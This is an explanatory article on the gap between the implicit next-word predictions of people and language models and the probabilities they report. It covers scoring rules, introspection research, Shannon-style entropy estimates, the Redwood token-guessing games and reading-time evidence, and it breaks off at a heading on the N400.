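# The gap between what people and language models predict and what they can report

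## What it means to have a prediction and to report it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes a probability for every word that could follow a piece of text. A person who reads the same text also expects some words more than others, mostly without noticing. The probabilities that people and models state when asked can differ a good deal from the ones that drove their predictions, and this difference is the reporting gap. It matters to anyone who relies on self-reports, such as a psychologist asking people how likely they thought something was or a user asking a chatbot how sure it is of an answer.

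### Implicit and stated distributions

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given some text, a model runs a long series of calculations that ends with a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The intermediate numbers in these calculations are called activations. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train a model in next-token prediction by showing it a great deal of text and adjusting it so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

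A system's implicit distribution is the set of probabilities its processing assigns to what may come next, whether or not it can state them. Its stated distribution is the set it reports when asked. For example, a person or machine predicting the next word of "The cat sat on the ..." might implicitly give "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3, "sofa" 0.15 and all other words together 0.05, but report 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05.

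Anyone with access to a language model's output layer can read its implicit distribution directly. Researchers have to infer a person's implicit distribution from behaviour or brain activity, which is harder and leaves more room for disagreement.

When a model writes "80%", it picks the token "80" from its distribution over what might follow a question about probabilities. It assigned 0.5 to "mat" in a different context. Nothing in how the model works forces these two distributions to agree, and training on ordinary text does little to connect them.

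Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give an extreme case of information that is present inside a model but missing from its answer. They gave nine numbered sentences to OLMo 3 32B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, and altered the activations at one sentence without changing the words. At an early checkpoint, a simple classifier trained on the activations identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answer was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of base training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the alteration was made six layers deeper in the network. The classifier also beat chance on an untrained network with random weights, so decoding information from a system does not show that the system predicts with it, as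 it must for that information to count as an implicit distribution.

### Scoring a prediction

Scoring a prediction usually starts with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what came next. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, so a word with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with probability one quarter has two.

| Next word | Implicit probability | Surprisal (bits) | Stated probability | Surprisal (bits) |
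|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| floor | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| sofa | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| other | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.05 | 4.32 |

Log loss is the average surprisal over many predictions. Perplexity is two raised to that average, roughly the number of equally likely options the predictor was choosing between. Someone who spreads their bets evenly over four words has a perplexity of four.

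Suppose the words occur at the implicit rates, so that "mat" follows half the time, and treat "other" as a single option. The predictor's implicit distribution then has an average surprisal of 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 1.65 bits, and a perplexity of about 3.1. Its stated distribution has an average surprisal of about 2.02 bits and a perplexity of about 4.1. The exaggerated 0.8 lowers surprisal by 0.68 bits when the word is "mat", but the stated distribution raises it by 1.58 bits when the word is "floor" or "sofa", which happens nearly as often.

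The difference of about 0.37 bits is the divergence of the stated distribution from the implicit one (its full name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). With p for the implicit and q for the stated probabilities, the formula is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)],

summed over the words w. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It isn't a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping p and q changes the result, here to about 0.30 bits.

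A second predictor might have an implicit distribution that really is 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and state it exactly. It would also score 4.1, but because it predicts badly, whereas the first predictor only reports badly. Nobody who sees only the stated numbers can tell which is which. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) raise this doubt about their own result in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, which compared people with models in word-guessing games. They found that people's perplexity was high, which they think was probably due in part to people being bad at giving calibrated probabilities. Asking only for the most likely word doesn't distinguish the two cat predictors either, since both would say "mat" and be right half the time. Telling them apart takes a second measurement that doesn't depend on the stated numbers.

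### Calibration and faithfulness

A stated probability can be wrong about the world or about the system that states it. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so 80% of the events that a forecaster calls 80% likely should happen. A report is faithful when it matches the internal state it describes, whether or not that state is correct.

The second cat predictor is faithful but not calibrated. It reports 0.8 because its implicit probability is 0.8, but "mat" appears only half the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term "honest mistakes" for errors like this, where a model is genuinely confident but wrong.

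A model can be calibrated without being faithful. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help separate its good answers from its bad ones. If we add to their example that the model's implicit confidence is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest, every report is off by 0.3. The model is still calibrated because calibration is a property of a whole set of reports, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, whereas faithfulness has to hold for each report.

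The standard measure of faithfulness comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). It scores how decisive a statement sounds and how confident the model is in it, both from 0 to 1, and subtracts the average gap between them from 1. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, estimate confidence by asking a model the same question many times and taking the share of answers that don't contradict the statement. This gives a distribution over answers instead of single tokens, with different wordings of one answer counted together. They score decisiveness using research on how people read hedges, in which "possible" corresponds to a probability around or just under one half and "quite likely" to 0.7 to 0.8. A predictor whose implicit probability for "mat" is 0.5 but who reports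 0.8 would score 0.7.

The terms in this literature can be a little misleading. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" to mean faithfulness, which it distinguishes from calibration to the facts.

Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness should be an easier goal than being right about the world. A model may lack the facts it needs to be right, but to be faithful it only needs to detect its own confidence, say 0.6, and choose words to match. The argument seems sound, but it only concerns what is possible in principle. Even though the confidence is inside the model, whether the model can use it to choose its words is an empirical question.

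### Rewarding an honest report

Forecasters' reports can differ from their beliefs because some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty for each guess is 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave to the word that occurred. A forecaster who believes the cat distribution and reports it can expect a penalty of about 0.64. Reporting 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 instead lowers the expected penalty to 0.56, and putting all the probability on "mat" lowers it to 0.50.

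A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way of scoring forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Write S(P, Q) for the penalty that a forecaster expects when stating P and believing Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P is Q. In the words of *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), "honesty is the best policy".

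Brier's own rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who believes "mat" has a probability of 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying 0.5 and 0.34 for saying 0.8. Surprisal is also strictly proper and, under the name log score, is probably the most widely used rule. For the log score, S(Q, Q) is the 1.65 bits from the cat example and S(P, Q) is the 2.02 bits. The difference of 0.37 bits is the divergence, which is the extra expected penalty for dishonesty. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) adds that the log score is the only proper rule that is local, meaning that the penalty depends only on the probability given to what happened. This holds when there are more than two possible outcomes. Locality is convenient with 50,000 tokens because the penalty can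 be computed without the probabilities of the other 49,999.

Developers train language models to lower the log score penalty on their implicit distribution. They don't train a model's answers to questions like "how likely is 'mat'?" this way unless they add that step later. This alone is a reason to expect the implicit probabilities to be better than the stated ones.

With people, a proper scoring rule scores the numbers they state and affects only their motives for stating them. Waghmare and Ziegel assume a rational forecaster who believes Q and chooses a report accordingly. If the forecaster has no access to Q, or can't turn a vague sense of likelihood into a number, no reward scheme will produce the right number.

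### Where an accurate self-report can come from

Suppose the predictor does say 0.5 for "mat". The report is accurate, but it could have come about in at least three ways.

*Inference from general knowledge.* The predictor may know that English speakers often finish this sentence with "mat" and answer "about half" on that basis, without consulting its own expectation. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that much human self-knowledge is like this. On these views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) calls self/other parity accounts, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about anyone else's, by applying a theory of how minds work. Language models can draw on a great deal of general knowledge, including knowledge about language models. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as an example of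 a true statement that a model probably takes from its training data or its instructions.

In *self-simulation*, the predictor runs the behaviour again and describes the result. A person can reread the sentence and notice which word comes to mind. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked whether its answer to a problem would be odd or even might work out the answer internally, then check whether it is odd or even. If each run yields only a word, self-simulation is a slow way to estimate a probability. Ten runs that produce "mat" five times suggest a probability of 0.5, with a typical error of about 16 percentage points.

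*Reading an internal state* means that some process registers the 0.5 itself and puts it into words. Such a report would change if the state changed, a condition that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls grounding. A model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" fails this condition if it is repeating what it learned in training. Lindsey also requires that the state influence the report internally, not through the model reading its own earlier output, and that the model represent the fact that it is in that state before describing it. A model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because it is inclined to say that word would not meet this last condition, which Lindsey concedes is hard to demonstrate directly.

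Philosophers usually discuss these differences in terms of privileged access, a route to facts about oneself that an equally informed outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing that you are hungry without having to watch your own behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* defines privileged access as being in a better position than anyone else to know one's own mental states, and a person in that position can still be wrong.

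Researchers disagree about how much of this to build into the word "introspection". Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, under which an accurate report of an internal state counts as introspection if that state helped to cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever helped to cause the report, but anyone in the room could have made it. Song, Lederman and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less.

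An experiment on models' "temperature", the setting that controls how readily they pick unlikely words, supports this. When asked to write a sentence and then judge their own temperature, models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, largely regardless of the real value. They were inferring the answer from general knowledge, which gives them no privileged access to the setting.

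Self-simulation is hard to classify. If the model writes out its continuation and reads it, an outsider can do the same just as easily. If the simulation stays inside the model, an outsider may be unable to match it, and Binder and colleagues are willing to call the result introspection. Lindsey would reserve that word for access to internal states and call this self-modelling or self-simulation. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) draws a similar distinction, with a benchmark meant to separate genuine self-modelling from outside inference and from simulation in text. The evidence that models have any privileged access is mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes.

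### What "conscious" means here

Conscious reasoning here means deliberate reasoning that a person or model can put into words. This is close to what some neuroscientists call access consciousness, which *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) describes as information becoming available to "report, reasoning, and flexible control".

Access to a prediction is different from subjective experience, the sense that there is something it is like to be you. Philosophers call this experience phenomenal consciousness, and *The state of AI consciousness research* distinguishes it from both intelligence and self-awareness. If a model correctly reports the 0.5 probability it gave "mat", we learn about its access to that prediction, but not whether it has experiences. Lindsey explicitly sets aside the question of experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see parallels between a language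 model's internal organisation and conscious processing in the brain, but they urge caution about comparisons with the human mind because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events.

The distinction matters for people too. Someone who is awake and attentive while reading about the cat can expect "mat" with a probability of one half and still have no access to that number.

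## Asking people which word comes next

Researchers can read a language model's predictions from its output layer, but they have to ask people for theirs. They can ask for just a word or a letter, which is easy to give but reveals little about the probabilities a person assigns to the alternatives. Asking for probabilities reveals more, but the results depend on both how well people predict and how well they report their predictions.

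### Completing sentences

In a cloze task, readers see the beginning of a sentence and write the word they expect next. The share of readers who write a word is its cloze probability. If 20 out of 40 readers continue "The cat sat on the ..." with "mat", the cloze probability of "mat" is 0.5. Psychologists use this as a standard measure of how predictable a word is. Readers don't have to state a number, which seems to avoid the gap between what they predict and what they can report.

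However, the 0.5 describes the group. Each reader might give "mat" a probability of one half and write whatever comes to mind, or half the readers might be sure of "mat" and the rest sure of something else. If all 40 shared the cat predictor's implicit distribution but wrote down the most likely word, they would all write "mat" and its cloze probability would be 1. Rare words are also a problem. With 40 readers, the smallest cloze probability above zero is 0.025. A word that nobody writes has a cloze probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, even if it would only mildly surprise a reader.

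*The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (2020) compared three neural language models with people's answers in a public cloze dataset. The models' predictions corresponded closely to people's answers, but the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially content words. This comparison measures how closely models resemble people, not which of them predicts the text better.

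Measuring how well people predict the next word requires checking their guesses against the word that actually came next. Shlegeris and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to do this. In a 2022 study by Goldstein and colleagues, the combined guesses of 50 people were right for 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2 was right for 36%. In a 1997 study by Owens and colleagues, eight people guessed missing words correctly 26% of the time, even though they could also see the words after the gap.

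### Guessing and betting on letters

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to know how predictable English is. His measure was its entropy, the average surprisal of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. No such predictor was available, so in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) he used people. They saw a passage up to some point and guessed the next letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. His subjects were his wife, Mary Shannon, and the engineer Barnard Oliver, and the text came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson.

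The number of guesses shows the order in which a person ranks the letters, but not how sure the person is. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 10% and the third 10%. The person may have had probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 every time, which gives an average surprisal of 0.92 bits. Or the person may have been certain 70% of the time and considered three letters equally likely the other 30%. The guess counts would be the same, but the average surprisal would be only 0.48 bits. Shannon's method therefore gives a range, and for a reader who has seen the preceding 100 letters, he put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

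Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978). The player spreads some capital over the 26 letters and the space. The bet on the correct symbol pays 27 times the stake, the other bets lose, and the player bets the new total on the next symbol. If the capital has grown by a factor of S after n symbols, the entropy estimate is

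log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S.

Someone who always puts half the money on the correct symbol multiplies the capital by 13.5 each time. The estimate is then 4.75 − 3.75, or 1 bit. In general, the formula gives the average surprisal of the bets. Betting in proportion to one's probabilities makes money fastest in the long run, so the game is the log score expressed in money.

Cover and King had 12 people bet on a passage from the book Shannon had used and got 1.34 bits per letter, just above the top of Shannon's range. Bets carry more information than guess counts because they show how sure the player is. But bets are stated probabilities, so a player who predicts well but bets badly makes English look less predictable than it is. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy. Cover and King, like Shannon, were measuring English, so their subjects' mistakes were a nuisance. In a study of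 the reporting gap, those mistakes are part of what is being measured.

### Guessing the next token

Comparisons between people and language models long relied on weaker evidence. One widely cited presentation put perplexity at about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The figure for people came from a study whose participants rated how human some sentences sounded but did not predict any words. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of much weaker models and extended it far beyond the data. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the resulting estimate.

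Shlegeris, Roger and Chan tried to do better with two online games, which they first described in a 2022 blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. With McLean, they turned the post into a paper, and a peer-reviewed revision appeared in a journal in 2024. The figures below are from that revision unless otherwise noted.

In the first game, the player works through a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of text from the web. At each step the player guesses the next token, then sees the right answer. The 60 players were staff and advisers of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. On the same text, GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with about a thousandth as many parameters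 as GPT-3, did better than every player.

Text isn't fully predictable, so nobody could be right every time. Since 56% may be close to the best possible score or far from it, the informative figure is the difference between players and models.

Practice made no visible difference to accuracy. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took roughly five hours, and they got between 26% and 32% right, around the average for all players. This is weak evidence about what practice could do, because it compares heavy players with the rest rather than each player's later guesses with their earlier ones, and because five hours is very little compared with a language model's training.

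Two features of the test might have favoured the models. First, some of the passages could have been in their training data, so Shlegeris and colleagues measured the open models' accuracy on text from their training set and on text held back from it. GPT-Neo-125M was right 48.1% of the time on the first and 48.3% on the second, so memorisation is a very unlikely explanation. Second, players had never studied GPT-2's vocabulary, in which, for example, a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one. The website stopped them from entering strings that weren't tokens, but it couldn't show them where the next word would split.

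To see how much this mattered, the researchers kept only the tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total. The gap between people and models shrank considerably. Fragments may well have been hard for people, but the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict much better than people do. The paper does not separate these two effects.

### From pairs of tokens to a perplexity

The first game can't give a perplexity because it collects no probabilities. Nobody could state 50,000 probabilities for each token, so in the second game the player compares only two tokens at a time. The player reads up to 120 tokens of text and sees two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one generated by GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2. The player then picks one of eleven probabilities: 1%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and 99%.

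Write h(x) for the probability that the player gives to token x, and r(x, y) for the ratio h(x)/h(y). Let y be the token that really came next. Since all the player's probabilities add up to 1, the ratios to y add up to 1/h(y), so

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y),

summed over every token x, including y itself. If the true word in the cat example is "floor", with a probability of 0.3, the ratios are 1.67 for "mat", 1 for "floor", 0.5 for "sofa" and 0.17 for everything else. They add up to 3.33, and 1/3.33 is 0.3. The player has revealed the probability of "floor" without stating it.

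Finding the full sum would still take about 50,000 questions per context, most of them about tokens that contribute almost nothing. The researchers therefore let GPT-2 small choose which tokens to ask about. If g(x) is the probability that GPT-2 small gives to x, likely tokens come up often, and dividing each ratio by g(x) corrects for this:

1/h(y) ≈ average of r(x, y) / g(x) over the sampled tokens.

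The table shows the calculation with made-up values of g, again treating "other" as one option.

| Token x | h(x) | r(x, floor) | g(x) | r(x, floor) / g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 2.78 |
| floor | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 5.00 |
| sofa | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 5.00 |
| other | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 1.67 |

If ten draws produce "mat" six times, "floor" twice and each of the others once, the last column averages 3.33, which is the correct value. Real draws usually don't match the expected proportions so closely, so the researchers multiplied each term by g(y), which gives an estimate of g(y)/h(y). A player who agrees exactly with GPT-2 small then gets a term of 1 for every pair, so luck in the draws matters less. The base-2 logarithm of the average is the number of bits by which the player's surprisal exceeds that of GPT-2 small. The researchers averaged this difference over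 all the contexts and added GPT-2 small's average surprisal to get the player's log loss, from which they calculated the perplexity.

Each person answered only some of the questions, so the calculation pools everyone's answers as if all people had the same distribution, an assumption that the blog post calls dubious. Sampling also tends to make the estimated perplexity too low. If the player finds a token plausible but GPT-2 small gives it a very low probability, that token adds a huge term when it is drawn, but with few draws it usually isn't. In a check on models whose true loss the researchers knew, estimates from about 40 draws per context were up to half a bit too low, which is a factor of about 1.4 in perplexity. The human data had only about ten draws per context. Shlegeris and colleagues judged the difference between people and models to be much larger than this error, and the bias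 makes the players look better than they are.

### A reward for ignoring a clue

Because one of the two tokens comes from GPT-2 small, the choice of tokens is a clue to which one is the original. Suppose the candidates are "mat" and "floor", with the probabilities in the table. Either the author wrote "mat" and the model generated "floor", with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or the author wrote "floor" and the model generated "mat", with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A player who knew these probabilities should give "mat" a probability of 0.10/0.28, or about 36%, of being the original. That answer would not reveal the ratio of the player's own probabilities for the two words. A player who thinks GPT-2 small writes exactly like a person would answer 50% every time, whatever that ratio was.

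The researchers wanted the player to answer as if the clue didn't exist, so they changed the reward. If the player says p for token x, the reward is g(x) log p when x is the original and g(y) log(1 − p) when y is. The first outcome has a probability proportional to h(x)g(y), and the second to h(y)g(x). The expected reward is therefore proportional to

g(x)g(y) [h(x) log p + h(y) log(1 − p)].

The factor g(x)g(y) is the same whatever the player says, so it has no effect on the best answer. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives h(x)/p = h(y)/(1 − p), and hence

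p* = h(x) / (h(x) + h(y)).

For "mat" against "floor", this is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The player's beliefs about GPT-2 small don't affect the result, because they enter only through the factor that cancels. The researchers can recover the ratio of 0.5 to 0.3 from an answer of 62.5%. But the nearest permitted answer is 60%, which gives a ratio of 1.5 instead of the true 1.67.

The mathematics is neat, but some players found the scoring hard to understand. Players see a question about how confident they are that a token appeared in the original text, and the literal answer is 36%. The instructions tell them to imagine instead that the other token was picked at random from all the rest, which makes the answer 62.5%. Someone who honestly answers the question on the screen can get a poor score. The derivation also assumes that people play optimally, which the paper calls "a questionable assumption".

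### What the second game found

The results come from 1,640 comparisons, made by 19 people who answered all 40 questions in one set and 11 who answered all 80 in another. People had higher perplexity than the GPT-2 models. Their perplexity stayed higher when the researchers repeatedly left out a random half of the players, so a few bad players aren't responsible. It also stayed higher when the researchers used only the 84 of 120 choices in which the right token was a whole word. So trouble with word fragments doesn't seem to explain the gap in this second game, though it may explain much of the gap in the first.

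The blog post found that people's perplexity was too high to fit Shannon's estimate. The text it used averaged 4.5 letters per token, so Shannon's 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter correspond to a perplexity between 7 and 60 per token, and Cover and King's figure to about 65. The post suggests that Shannon's two subjects may have been more able or better practised, and that players of the second game may have lost points through poor calibration and the limited choice of answers.

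Limiting players to eleven answers matters most when one token is almost certain. Suppose GPT-2 small gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and the alternative it draws a probability of 0.0001. To match the model, a player would have to give odds of 9,900 to 1, which would contribute a term of 1 to the average. The most extreme answer available, 99%, gives odds of 99 to 1 and contributes a term of 100. An answer of 90% contributes 1,100. All three players know which token is right, but their estimated perplexities will be very different.

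The same limit would hurt models' scores, so Shlegeris and colleagues also scored them with their ratios rounded to the eleven answers. For the revised paper they tried coarser scales as well, one with five answers from 10% to 90% and one with only 20%, 50% and 80%. Coarser rounding raised the models' perplexity a lot, so their finer distinctions evidently carried information. It hardly changed people's perplexity, even though it merged answers such as 90% and 99%, which suggests that people's choices between those answers carried little.

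One commenter on the post also found it harder to decide how confident to be than to tell which token was more likely, and lost the most points by confusing 90% with 99%. This player scored 747 points on the 40-question set, compared with 755 for GPT-2 small and 866 for the next larger GPT-2. Another commenter scored 175, far below even a two-layer toy model. These are two volunteers' own accounts, but the first suggests that someone with a good sense of probabilities can come close to GPT-2 small.

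Peer review prompted the tests of whole words, memorisation and coarser rounding. The paper states its conclusion more cautiously than the post did. The post said that people were worse than a two-layer model at comparing tokens, while the paper says they are worse than GPT-2 small, which has about eight times as many parameters. The paper acknowledges that some people might beat GPT-2 small with enough practice. It gives GPT-3's accuracy in the first game as 56%, up from 49% in the post, and doesn't explain the change. Roger, who ran the second experiment, later called the original results slightly overstated but remained confident that even the smallest models used in practice to generate text are far better than people at this task.

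### Whether the games reach the brain's own predictions

The longest dispute in the post's comments was about whether the games measure human prediction at all. Another participant called the main critic Jacob, and he was almost certainly the AI entrepreneur Jacob Cannell. Cannell has argued elsewhere that the brain's language areas and language models compute much the same thing.

The objection assumes that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. If so, its language areas probably contain something like a distribution over the next word. But the game doesn't measure that distribution directly. A player has to read a passage, make the prediction available to deliberate reasoning, turn it into a guess or a percentage, and click on it, all with almost no practice. A low score could come from a failure at any of these steps. On this view, using the game to judge how well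 people predict text is like connecting GPT-3 to a robot with a camera, having it play the game on a screen without further training, and concluding from the result that GPT-3 can't predict text. A fair comparison would require a model to play the same game through the same screen and mouse.

One commenter replied that this objection would undermine almost any comparison between people and machines. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would also have struggled if it had needed to recognise the board through a camera and move the stones with a robot arm. The critic answered that Go players have trained at Go for years, while the people in these games were beginners. Another commenter cared only about what machines can do in practice. A calculator is useful for arithmetic even though it can't read a sum off a blackboard, and a prediction in someone's head is of little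 use if the person can't report it.

That reply is fair if the aim is to know which system gives better predictions on request, but the objection seems right when it comes to finding out what people implicitly expect. The second game compares people's stated distribution with the models' implicit one, because the researchers took the models' ratios directly from the output layer. Only the players had to report their expectations. The objection applies less to the first game, which asks for no probabilities, and people did worse there too. Even so, a player has to notice which word comes to mind and work out how it divides into tokens.

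Giving people more practice might settle part of the question. One commenter suggested that after months of play, people would learn to use their intuitive predictions, much as they learn to ride a bicycle or type. The critic agreed but thought the experiment too expensive, and proposed training a vision model on the same game and comparing how quickly it and people improve. A third suggestion was to have people practise for a few days, measure the gain from each doubling of practice time, and extrapolate.

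The critic also made the bolder claim that the brain's own next-word predictions are probably at least as good as those of the language models of 2022. They reasoned that skills such as reading, writing and mathematics grow out of prediction, and that people had more of these skills than the models did. Opponents replied that people may do mathematics in a way that has little to do with predicting internet text. The premise that people are more skilled is also weaker now, because models have since matched or overtaken most people on many such tasks.

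A more specific reply was that perplexity rewards predicting which of several similar words a writer will choose. This choice rarely matters to a listener, who needs to grasp the speaker's meaning and mood, so a brain that learns what is useful might ignore it. Suppose a reader thinks the next word is equally likely to be "sofa" or "couch". The reader's loss is one bit whichever word appears. A model that has learned the author's habit of writing "couch" and gives it a probability of 0.95 has a loss of only 0.07 bits when the author does so. The difference doesn't affect how well the reader understands the text, but over thousands of words such differences add up to a much higher perplexity for the reader. If this is right, there may be no circuit anywhere in the brain that would beat GPT-3 on this measure, even if the player could report the circuit's predictions perfectly.

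The critic responded that a brain can't know in advance which details will matter later and has enough capacity to learn many of them, but conceded that perplexity may not be the best measure. Neither side had evidence about how much word-choice detail the brain keeps. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue from reading behaviour that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can. Reading behaviour bears on the bolder claim more directly than any game score, because it can reflect expectations that readers never have to report.

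People were worse than GPT-2 at predicting text, even though they were better at producing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought a better test of a language model would be whether judges can tell long passages of its text from human writing. An opponent objected that if the standard is whatever people write, people are perfect by definition and no model could surpass them. The opponent suggested collecting people's continuations of a passage, counting how often they match the real one and converting the result into a perplexity. With one-word continuations, this is close to a cloze task.

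No published study seems to have run the comparison the critic asked for, in which a model plays either game as a person does. In 2022 that would have required building a special system, but current models can read a screen and operate a mouse. Researchers could also run a simpler version without a screen or mouse by showing a model the passage and the two tokens, having it write one of the eleven percentages, and scoring the answer by the same rule. A model whose output layer gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 and "floor" 0.3 would have to write "60%" to match those probabilities, and nobody yet knows how much of its advantage over people the model would keep.

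## Signs of prediction in reading times and brain recordings

A guessing game can't separate poor prediction from poor reporting, which was the core of Cannell's objection to the games of Shlegeris and colleagues. Studies of reading times and brain recordings don't require people to report their predictions. People read or listen as usual, and researchers check whether their reactions depend on how predictable each word was. If readers react differently to two words that nobody would have offered as a guess, they have expectations that their guesses don't show.

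### Slowing down for unlikely words

Researchers measure reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. With either method, people spend less time on words that the context makes predictable. *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences* gives the example of "shark", which people read faster after "The coast guard had warned that someone had seen a" than after "The zoo keeper explained that the lifespan of a".

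In 2013 Smith and Levy worked out the shape of this effect, taking each word's probability from a statistical language model. Reading time rose in a straight line with surprisal:

reading time ≈ a + b × surprisal.

Here a is the time the word would take if the reader were certain it was coming, which depends on things like the word's length, and b is the extra time for each bit of surprisal. Because surprisal is a logarithm, every halving of a word's probability adds the same amount of time. A drop from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4 slows the reader as much as a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

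Reading times could have followed a different pattern. Suppose a reader silently guesses one word, choosing each word with a frequency equal to its probability, and saves 50 milliseconds whenever the guess is right. Over many readings, the average saving is proportional to the word's probability, so two unlikely words take almost the same time to read. The table compares this reader with one who takes an extra 5 milliseconds per bit of surprisal. The millisecond figures are made up.

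| Probability of the word | Surprisal (bits) | Extra time, guesser (ms) | Extra time, logarithmic reader (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 38 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 49 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 9.0 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.0002 | 12.3 | 50 | 61 |

One explanation for the logarithmic pattern is that reading a word means revising one's expectations, and bigger revisions take longer. If the cat sentence ends in "floor", the probability of that word rises from 0.3 to 1 and the others fall to 0. The size of this revision, measured by the divergence D(new‖old), is 1 × log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits, which is the surprisal of "floor". In general, a new word rules out every interpretation that doesn't contain it and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/P(word), so the divergence is always −log₂ P(word).

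Not every experiment found a logarithmic effect. Brothers and Kuperberg wrote their own sentences, took the probabilities from a cloze task, and found a proportional effect like the guesser's. Other researchers found that very unlikely words slow readers even more than the logarithm implies. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, point out that a cloze task would need millions of answers per context to accurately measure low probabilities, where the theories differ most.

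One analysis of six English datasets, with over 2.2 million data points, used a neural network that could learn a curve of any shape and that allowed for word length, word frequency and delayed effects. The network learned a roughly logarithmic curve relating a word's probability to its reading time. If reading times fell in proportion to a word's probability, they should level off once that probability drops below about 2%, but they kept rising. The logarithmic curve also did better than the alternatives on data that was not used to train the network.

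Readers are therefore sensitive to differences in probability among unlikely words. A cloze task with 40 people would probably miss two words with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0002, but readers would tend to slow down more for the second. By contrast, when players in the second game of Shlegeris and colleagues had to state a probability, their choices between 90% and 99% seemed to carry little information. This difference between reading times and stated probabilities is some of the best evidence that people's predictions contain information they can't report.

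In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, an increase of one standard deviation in surprisal lengthened reading time by only about 2.1%. Surprisal had less effect when people did a memory task while reading, so even sensitivity that people don't report seems to need some mental effort.

### The N400

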